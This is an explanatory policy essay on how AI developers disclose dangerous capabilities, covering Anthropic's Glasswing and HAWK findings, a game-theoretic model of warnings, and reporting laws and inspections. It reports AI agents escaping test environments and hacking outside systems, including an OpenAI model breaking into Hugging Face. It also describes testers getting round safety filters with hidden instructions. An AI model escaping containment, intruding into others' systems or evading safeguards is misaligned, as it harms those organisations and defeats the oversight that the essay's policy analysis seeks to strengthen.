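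Eleven organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then adding about 150 organisations. In October it moved the members into a broader programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

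Unlike the imagined case, Anthropic's programme had no independent coordinator, so Anthropic chose the defenders. A hospital or a foreign power company outside the group had to wait for others to patch the software it used. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be better suited to run the work in the long term.

Second, Anthropic told the public about the capability while most of the flaws were still unfixed. It had some good reasons. More than 50 organisations could hardly have kept the model secret for long, and everyone else who runs software needed to prepare for faster attacks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for the restriction, while Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competitor, so he is not a neutral judge,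 but warning that a model is dangerously good at something also advertises the model.

### HAWK and the backlog of unpatched flaws

A second case involving the same model went much more smoothly. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, with some guidance from one researcher, found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack cut the work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million.

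Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to US officials and industry partners, and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day (The Hacker News, 2026). They had known about the attack for at least four weeks, but withdrawing HAWK earlier would have revealed the news before the agreed date.

The HAWK case was about as easy as coordinated disclosure gets. The scheme had one group of owners and no users, so withdrawing it solved the problem, and anyone could test the attack by running it. Other results can take much longer to check. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it worked.

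A serious weakness in the full version of AES would be far harder to disclose safely, because replacing the cipher in every bank, phone and payment terminal would take years. A 90-day disclosure deadline would leave nearly all of them exposed. Anthropic has asked academics, governments and companies to work out in advance what researchers should do if they find one.

Ordinary software flaws can already overwhelm the people who fix them. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that language models were finding so many bugs that people struggled to sort, check and repair them all. By June, the first Glasswing partners alone had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and somebody has to write, test and release a patch for each one.

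Anthropic's partners, such as Apple and Google, can pay their own engineers to check and fix reported flaws, but volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and even a mistaken report takes up their time. In April, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source groups, which would be $400 per flaw if they had 10,000 to repair.

A large backlog also makes the disclosure deadline harder to enforce. Publishing thousands of unpatched flaws on schedule would help attackers exploit them, but waiting for every patch would remove the maintainers' main reason to hurry. A developer can ease the problem by reporting the worst flaws first and sending a tested patch with each report. It could also pay for the maintainers' time, since its model created the extra work.

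### What a public warning tells a rival

Ding examines the risk that a public warning will speed up a rival's research, apart from any help it gives attackers. The rival may infer from the warning that the developer has made progress, and work faster in response. Ding's model has one developer and one rival, and its example uses invented numbers.

The developer finishes a safety test that has a 20% chance of producing hazard evidence. A developer is "advanced" if it has passed a research milestone but the rival can still catch up. Stronger models are more likely to do dangerous things, so a developer with hazard evidence has a 70% chance of being advanced, compared with 10% for a developer without it.

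A developer with evidence of a hazard either publishes a warning or stays silent. The work of reporting, such as confirming the result and removing dangerous details, lowers its payoff by between 0 and 12. Its gains include protection from an accident that would hurt it too, and any subsidy or good publicity. If the rival pursues, an advanced developer loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1, because it has a smaller lead to lose.

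The rival gains 10 from pursuit if the developer is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It loses 3 by pursuing in either case, and another 3 from added risk if the danger is real. A warning proves that the danger is real, so pursuit is then worthwhile only if the rival puts the chance that the developer is advanced at 60% or more. Without news, the rival would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up, so it keeps to its planned pace.

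Suppose the return is 4. If the rival never pursued, every developer with a reporting cost below 4 would warn, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced developers, so the rival would do better to pursue. If the rival always pursued, advanced developers would warn only when their cost was below 1, and other developers only when theirs was below 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced developers, so the rival would lose money by pursuing.

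The outcome lies between these extremes, with the rival speeding up after 60.61% of warnings. At that rate, 18.18% of advanced developers with hazard evidence report it, compared with 28.28% of less advanced ones. Exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers, so the rival is indifferent between speeding up and waiting. A less advanced developer with a reporting cost of 3 would publish its hazard evidence, while an advanced developer with the same cost and evidence would hide it.

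### Why larger rewards can backfire

A government that wanted more warnings might pay for them. In Ding's example, a higher return for warning does bring in more warnings, with the largest proportional increase among advanced developers. Warnings would then be a stronger sign of progress, so the rival pursues more often. This discourages just enough advanced developers to bring their share of warnings back to 60%. Someone who checked only how many warnings came in and who sent them would think the policy was working and miss that the race had sped up.

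Each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, but pursuit raises that chance by 4 points. A warning therefore reduces risk on average as long as the chance of pursuit is below 75%. When the return is 7, pursuit is certain, so each warning adds 1 percentage point of risk. A third of advanced developers and half of the others with hazard evidence now report.

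The table gives the results for public warnings alone and for the confidential channels discussed below. The row for a confidential channel alone comes from applying Ding's formulas to the same numbers.

| Reporting arrangement | Chance of pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Public only, no outside reward (return 0.75) | 11% | −0.0202 |
| Public only, safest reward (return 2.475) | 38% | −0.0394 |
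| Public only, return 4 | 61% | −0.0244 |
| Public only, return 7 | 100% | +0.0767 |
| Confidential only, return 3.75 | No public warnings | −0.1250 |
| Both, returns 4 and 3.75 | 8% | −0.1593 |

These changes are small compared with the starting risk of 3.6%, because most developers in the example have no hazard evidence and most of those with evidence stay silent. The comparison between rows matters more than the size of any figure.

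In this model, a voluntary warning always lowers the risk of an accident if the developer gets no outside reward for it. The developer suffers in an accident too, so it will choose to warn only if the defenders' work reduces the risk by more than rivals' pursuit raises it. The guarantee fails if the developer also gains from the warning in another way, such as through publicity. It could also fail if the warning protected the developer's own customers while the faster race endangered other people. Altman's jibe about marketing therefore matters to the safety question. If the Glasswing announcement was worth a lot to Anthropic as advertising, the decision to make it is weaker evidence that it made the world safer.

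### Adding a confidential channel

Ding then lets developers report to defenders through a confidential channel that the rival cannot observe. In the example, this channel reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and the developer's return falls from 4 to 3.75.

Using the confidential channel would lower an advanced developer's return by 0.25 but avoid pursuit by the rival, which could lower it by 3. The developer would therefore choose the confidential channel if the chance of pursuit after a public warning were above 0.25 divided by 3, or 8.33%. If all advanced developers did so, only the others would warn in public, and the rival would stop pursuing. Some advanced developers would then go back to warning in public. The chance of pursuit settles at 8.33%, and about a third of the advanced developers that report use the confidential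 channel.

When developers can also report in confidence, accident risk falls by 0.1593 percentage points, compared with 0.0244 when they can only warn publicly. About four-fifths of the larger reduction comes from public warnings, which provoke much less pursuit of the capability once advanced developers can report confidentially instead. More developers also report, and the share of advanced developers with hazard evidence who do so rises from 18.18% to 31.25%. A confidential channel alone reduces risk less than both channels together, because public warnings reach more defenders.

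This result assumes that the confidential channel never leaks. Suppose instead that the rival learned of a quarter of confidential reports in time to act on them. Only advanced developers use the channel, so the rival would infer from a leaked report that the sender was advanced and would certainly pursue. With the same numbers, the chance of pursuit after a public warning rises to about 33%, and the reduction in risk shrinks to about 0.084 points. That is roughly half the benefit of a leak-free channel, but more than three times the benefit of public warnings alone.

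Ding also assumes that a warning proves the danger without directly revealing the developer's progress, that the rival can still catch up, and that it would do so by taking more risk. Anthropic's Glasswing announcement didn't meet the first assumption because it included benchmark scores, which left rivals with less to infer. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own restricted cyber access programme. Ding notes that the programme had existed since February and that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Widening access for defenders is also different from rushing to train a stronger model.

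The model is more useful for deciding where confidential channels could work. In cybersecurity, some of the most important defenders also compete with the developer making the disclosure. Google makes both the Chrome browser and the Gemini models, so Anthropic could not have protected Chrome's users without telling a rival what Mythos Preview could do. Even without benchmark scores, Google would have learned much the same from the reported flaws. In biology, the main defenders are health agencies, vaccine makers and firms that make DNA, and few of them train frontier models. A confidential channel could reach them without alerting other developers.

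### Channels between companies

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" with each other and with governments.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all of them signed an agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and what *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* called "capability advances". Later documents refer to "capabilities of concern", which seems to leave out ordinary progress. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or improving safeguards, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting,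 and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

This arrangement should work well for jailbreaks, because a company that describes a new way past its safeguards reveals little about its lead, and the others can check their own models for the same weakness. It should work much less well for hazard evidence, because everyone who receives the report is a competitor. The limits on use might stop a member from copying a method, but its executives would still know that a rival has pulled ahead. Under Ding's assumptions, that knowledge is enough to cause pursuit. The Forum therefore can't replace a channel that keeps information from rivals as well as the public.

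The limited published record fits this expectation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* stated in February 2026 that members had shared information of all three kinds. Its specific examples were security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and it gave no example of a dangerous capability. The Forum also reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members but does not say how many reports they exchanged or what they fixed. Because the Forum represents its member companies, outsiders have good reason to want figures.

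A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell whether or how the Forum enforces its agreement, because the full text isn't public. The same person thought managers might approve sharing safety research with other companies more readily than publishing it, since sharing carries less risk of bad publicity. That would help with safety methods that one company has and others lack, even if the Forum does little for evidence of hazards.

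Newer efforts are wider but have yet to fill this gap. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Antitrust law may limit what they can tell each other. The three companies also hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

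On 29 September, the heads of six companies, including two outside the Forum (xAI and Nvidia), signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises of internal controls, outside audits, board oversight and regular meetings, but no route for passing evidence of hazards to the people who defend against them. If an auditor found that a model could design a dangerous virus, the accord would require that the company's board be told, but not a health agency.

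### Channels to governments

Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with US officials and gave them early copies of its HAWK paper. These contacts depended on one company's judgement and relationships. A smaller developer, or a researcher who finds a danger in someone else's model, may not know whom to call. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people who find a danger but have no trusted way to report it may publish too early and alert attackers. They propose that independent researchers report to both the developer and the coordinator, and that developers publish clear instructions for reporting.

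As of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. It argued that voluntary sharing should not trigger a legal duty to file an incident report, because companies would share less if it did. The Forum's members would benefit from such a rule, but the reasoning is sound for early warning signs that fall short of an incident. The rule should not let a company avoid reporting an actual accident because it had already mentioned the problem to officials.

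The government's treatment of Fable 5 in June probably made companies warier of reporting dangerous capabilities, because a single reported jailbreak led to two models going offline. A developer that expects this response has a strong reason to keep quiet about its own findings, or to describe them so mildly that nobody acts. Officials could reduce this fear by explaining what evidence would lead them to restrict a model and by letting the developer respond before they do. They could not rule out restrictions, since some findings would justify them.

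The choice of office matters for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues suggested several offices that could house the coordinator. One was the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, which had experience of receiving reports on AI capabilities. It looks like a poor choice after June 2026, when the government used export controls to shut down Fable 5. They also suggested the department's AI Safety Institute, partly because it belongs to a standards agency with no power to punish companies. Developers would probably speak more freely to testers than to enforcers, provided they believed that the testers would not pass every report to the enforcers in the same department.

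## Legal reporting duties and outside inspection

Developers decide what to disclose through a confidential channel. The law can compel reports they would rather not make, but officials then need a way to tell when a report is missing or wrong. California and New York have passed laws that explicitly cover internal deployment, and a European Union law arguably does too.

### What the three laws require

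California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

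The company must publish a summary of its risk tests only when it makes a model available to a third party, so keeping a model like Anthropic's Model 2 internal avoids that duty. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The final bill caps penalties at $1 million. An earlier version would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million and made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

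New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties from January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a company to register every two years, pay a share of the regulator's costs, and get the regulator's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule. The regulator can add reporting requirements, so it could ask for figures that the legislature did not list. The 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

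The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these. Companies can comply by following a Code of Practice, which calls for a high-level framework and a much more detailed report on each model. The report must cover how the company has used the model to develop or test others. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that this report is due only when the company places the model on the market, so regulators may not learn about months of internal use until then.

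| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model has some link to New York | Systemic-risk model on the EU market; coverage of purely internal models is uncertain |
| Content on internal use | Summary of risk assessments, normally quarterly | The same | High-level framework; detailed report once the model is on the market |
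| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

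The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. California's maximum would be $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, so California's fine alone is unlikely to make the company reveal something valuable.

Under SB 53, a company can still face a penalty for breaking its own published framework or making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

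### The breach that fell outside California's law

The best-known test of SB 53 came in July, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Under the law's definitions, a company must report a loss of control or tampering with a model's weights if someone dies or is injured, and must report harm from a catastrophic risk. The breach hurt nobody and caused no known damage near $1 billion. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is harmed, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This rule does not necessarily cover an escape from a test environment, because a model can escape without deceiving anyone.

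Late amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, which excluded many near misses. Near misses are among the most useful incidents to report because they can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. The EU's Code would probably have covered the breach if the model fell within the Act, because the Code requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even for unreleased models.

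State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill in 2024. Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced in November. His administration recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and emergency powers to shut down models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

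On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would turn many of these ideas into law. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that it would extend California's rules to more companies and to model development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He supports the bill but expects its sponsors to fix some technical problems. SB 27, introduced the same day, would limit the share of computing that companies devote to AI research. To enforce that limit, officials would need to know how companies divide their computing, which is among the most commercially sensitive facts about internal deployment.

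### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper examined the laws as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act expect a company to review the risks before using a model "extensively internally", but their scope is unclear because neither defines "extensively". A model that helps to write its successor is both a research project and a working tool, so a company could call months of heavy use "development". The laws could instead apply once staff rely on a model for important work, or once it can reach sensitive systems. Such a rule would closely match the risk but depend on honest reporting. A threshold based on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, though it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

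The laws also rely on assessments at fixed points, which can miss the constant changes to internal models. Staff can retrain a model on company code, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions. If 30 daily updates each improved a model's score by 1%, the total improvement would be about 35%, even though no single update looked important. The EU's Code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the company decides which changes are material.

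Regulators can't see which models developers have built but not released. Users, journalists and competitors may notice a problem with a model on sale, but not with an internal one. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would still have to know which company to ask and what to ask for. New York's register will identify companies but not their internal models, and the quarterly summaries need not include the underlying test results.

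The third gap is probably the most serious, because regulators can't close the other two without information. The law could require a company to give regulators a dated list of its internal models above the computing threshold, updated within days of each model's first use. The list would let officials ask about a model before the company's next quarterly summary, and would reveal little about how the company built it.

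Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after an early version was in internal use, so a quarterly report on a model like that could reach officials after the public already knew about it. Stix and colleagues propose that companies give selected government agencies a system card before internal deployment begins. That would avoid this delay, but companies would have to decide when internal deployment begins.

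### What companies could disclose

The state laws leave companies to decide what goes into their summaries. Charnock and colleagues propose a more specific list and suggest which details companies could publish and which they should show only to regulators or trusted evaluators.

| Category | Examples | Risk to the company | Public summary | Private report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models, scores on research tests, share of computing | Reveals strategy or a new training run; may provoke rivals | Broad differences from public models; shared origins after a short delay | Detailed computing figures; shared origins immediately |
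| Usage | Tasks, length of unsupervised work, human review of changes to training | Reveals working methods and new uses; may attract criticism | General kinds of task | Specific training processes and degree of autonomy |
| Safety measures | Monitoring, stress tests, tests for misaligned behaviour | Shows people or models how to evade safeguards | Alignment methods and a general account of safeguards | Monitoring details and weaknesses |
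| Governance | Banned uses, staff access, incident response | Exposes poor management | Policies in outline | Access details and audit results |

Some of these risks justify secrecy better than others. Publishing figures on computing power could speed up a race, but a company that lets its models change training code without human review may keep that secret mainly to avoid embarrassment, which is a much weaker reason.

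Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that have large benefits and fairly small drawbacks: how the abilities of a company's internal models differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards apply to the internal models, which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond to them, and what share of the changes to its training process human experts review. The last figure would be especially useful if the company also explained what the review involves, because a quick glance at a thousand lines of code could count as a review.

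Pressure to publish can also make companies less willing to look for problems, since anything they find may become bad news. A company might use a rival's weaker safeguards to argue that its own are good enough. Confidential reports make companies less reluctant to look for problems, but they reduce the public pressure to improve.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly reports could become "bureaucratic sludge" if officials do not analyse them. A proposal that Charnock and colleagues cite would tie the length of each report to how much has changed since the last one. A company could then file a short confirmation when little has changed and a full report after a big jump in capability.

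Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. This seems too optimistic, because the record will deter a company only if it expects someone to discover the truth.

### Inspection by outside evaluators

METR has checked Anthropic's claims in two ways. For a report on the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging the company's work, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions. Separately, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The company did not know about these vulnerabilities, so reading its description of its safeguards might never have revealed them.

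In 2026 METR also published the first assessment of internal deployment across companies. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use the strongest models they had internally. Assessing several companies together helps evaluators identify safeguards that may look impressive in a single-company review but are weaker than those at other companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI have let two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways to hide instructions in other material, disguise requests in code and get around the safeguards in general. The companies used these findings to strengthen the filters.

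These inspections were voluntary, so companies influenced what the evaluators could see. The UK and US institutes are publicly funded. METR relies on donations and says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Its published criticism of Anthropic's February risk report shows that an invited evaluator can fault a company publicly. But METR needs companies to invite it back, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

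Companies may show evaluators more if the results stay confidential, but then the public can't tell whether a company fixed the problems the evaluator found. One compromise would be to publish the evaluator's overall conclusion and a list of the information the company refused to provide, while keeping private any details that could help an attacker or competitor.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

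Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring outside audits. Under a law the governor signed on 6 July, each company must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

These audits will check whether companies follow their own published standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with weak standards could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious standards. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, who may hesitate to give a client bad news.

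Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own auditors. In an experiment on 473 plants, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead gave some plants randomly assigned auditors, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, but Illinois could assign and pay auditors in the same way. New York already plans to collect its regulator's costs from the companies.

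An annual audit can miss a model that appears and disappears between visits. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods, could watch changes as they happen. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site and have real-time access to monitoring data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also calls for evaluators inside frontier companies.

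An embedded evaluator may come to see the company's staff as colleagues and may need their help to understand the company's work. The company may also be the evaluator's most likely next employer. An agency can reduce these risks to independence by rotating evaluators, sending them in pairs and restricting their later employment at the company, though a long ban would make it harder to recruit experts.

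The same small group of people already moves between writing policy, enforcing it and working for AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) provides guidance on putting SB 53 into practice. Since finishing their work on it, one of its 13 writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show why strict rules against such changes could leave regulators short of people who understand the subject, though they are not evidence that anyone gave biased advice.

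Critics also use "capture" to mean that large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this complaint about Amodei's plan. The complaint is weaker against a reporting duty that exempts companies with revenue below $500 million than it would be against a rule that required an expensive inspection for a licence to train large models.

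Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about these problems, even though California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees may know about an internal model that no outside evaluator has asked to see. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on how they are handling a complaint.

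SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something dangerous in another team's model may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing the protection. "Illusion" goes a little too far, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees. SB 53 also helps the employees it covers. If they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must give clear and convincing proof of a legitimate reason for it.

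In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI was about employees' freedom to talk to outside evaluators. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and it denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

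The researchers rejected this explanation and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who was right. It would help to know what the researchers told METR, what OpenAI had authorised them to share and whether it had punished similar breaches before. A company needs some control over confidential information even when an evaluator has agreed to protect it. But if employees can lose their jobs for crossing an unclear boundary, they will tell evaluators less than the company officially allows.

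SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if their work put them within its definition. METR is neither an authority nor a supervisor, so the law does not specifically protect reports to it. An inspection law could fix this by allowing employees to speak privately to an approved evaluator about anything within the inspection's scope. The company could still forbid them to give the evaluator unrelated trade secrets.

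This kind of protection would also make inspections more useful, because an evaluator can ask better questions after an employee has explained where the weak points are. The employee would not have to persuade a journalist or make the information public.

### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it but had passed none. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

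Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Requiring approval could prevent a dangerous release, but it would also give companies another reason to keep their best models internal, unless the law required similar checks for internal models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would address withheld models more directly by placing government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let officials require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and companies could have developed several new generations of models by then.

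A federal law could improve on the state laws by giving one well-funded agency access to all the leading US developers. It could also help national security officials assess the most sensitive findings. But after the government's treatment of Fable 5, developers may be wary of showing such an agency more than the law requires.

### The European investigations

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission had already asked the companies how they contain and test their models, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

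Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The companies' best argument is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when the model broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had not yet used the model for ordinary work, it can argue that the whole incident happened during development.

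The Commission could reply that Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, and that Hugging Face's systems were real. But the Act uses that phrase for planned tests of how a system performs its intended task outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape may not qualify.

The other reply depends on how the companies used their models. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for "own use". The Act's introduction says that a company that builds its own model into such a system should count as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that this would cover most models used for real work inside a company. The Act separately exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a tool for speeding up commercial AI development would not qualify.

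On that reading, the cases could depend on whether the companies were already using the models for other work when the tests went wrong. Regulators lack this kind of information. The Commission can ask for it, but a company that thinks the exemption applies may refuse or challenge the request in court.

A further difficulty is that Kwon and Casper's argument concerns a system that a company uses internally in the EU. If only staff in San Francisco use a model, its developer can argue that it hasn't put the model into service there. Anthropic and OpenAI sell other models in the EU, which gives the Commission some leverage, but the Commission can't fine them without a breach of the Act.

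A broad ruling for the companies would leave Europe with little power over dangerous tests of unreleased models, but one for the Commission could subject ordinary experiments to the Act, including small ones run entirely on a secure computer. The Commission could limit this burden by focusing on tests where a model has dangerous capabilities and some possible way to reach the outside world.

### Cost, secrecy, staff and jurisdiction

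Developers already produce most of the information that these laws require. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to spend the most on setting up a list of internal models and a reporting process, and less on each later report. They give no dollar estimate, but preparing a summary from existing test results should cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

Inspection needs much scarcer resources. If Rein's three-week exercise is typical, one person repeating it at four companies every quarter would spend 12 of the 13 weeks on site and still test only part of their systems. An agency would need several teams, its own computing power, and salaries high enough to attract people from AI companies. AI tools could help evaluators search records and test safeguards, though they should be careful about relying on a model from the company they are inspecting.

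Regulators can limit the risk to confidential information by collecting no more than they need. A stolen quarterly summary might embarrass a company or inform a rival, but stolen weights could let someone run the model. Inspectors should examine weights on the developer's secure computers wherever possible, instead of taking copies as the 2025 Senate bill would allow. Banks, drug companies and nuclear plants already show regulators confidential information, so commercial secrecy justifies careful procedures but not an exemption from inspection.

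Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three American states' laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. That standard may not last if Congress passes a law that overrides them. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a model built for the military could be exempt from some of its requirements. A foreign developer that neither operates nor sells in these places would have little reason to report to any of them.

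These limits make it unrealistic to inspect every developer for now. Regulators could instead require all large developers to list their internal models and report serious incidents, including near misses. They could then send their few inspectors to companies whose models are the most capable or have suddenly improved, and to those where an employee's account contradicts the official report.

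## Paying for disclosure

A developer that would lose by disclosing its work might still do so for money, but secrets are hard to buy. Suppose a start-up offers a frontier developer a cheaper way to train models. The frontier developer can't tell what the method is worth until it has seen it, and after that it has no need to pay. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) calls this "a fundamental paradox". A buyer might base its offer on what similar information has been worth, but the owner of an unusually good method would then refuse the price, while owners of poor ones would accept.

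A non-disclosure agreement helps a start-up only if the start-up can later find out that the buyer used its method, and prove it in court. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many relationships with investors never form because founders fear imitation.

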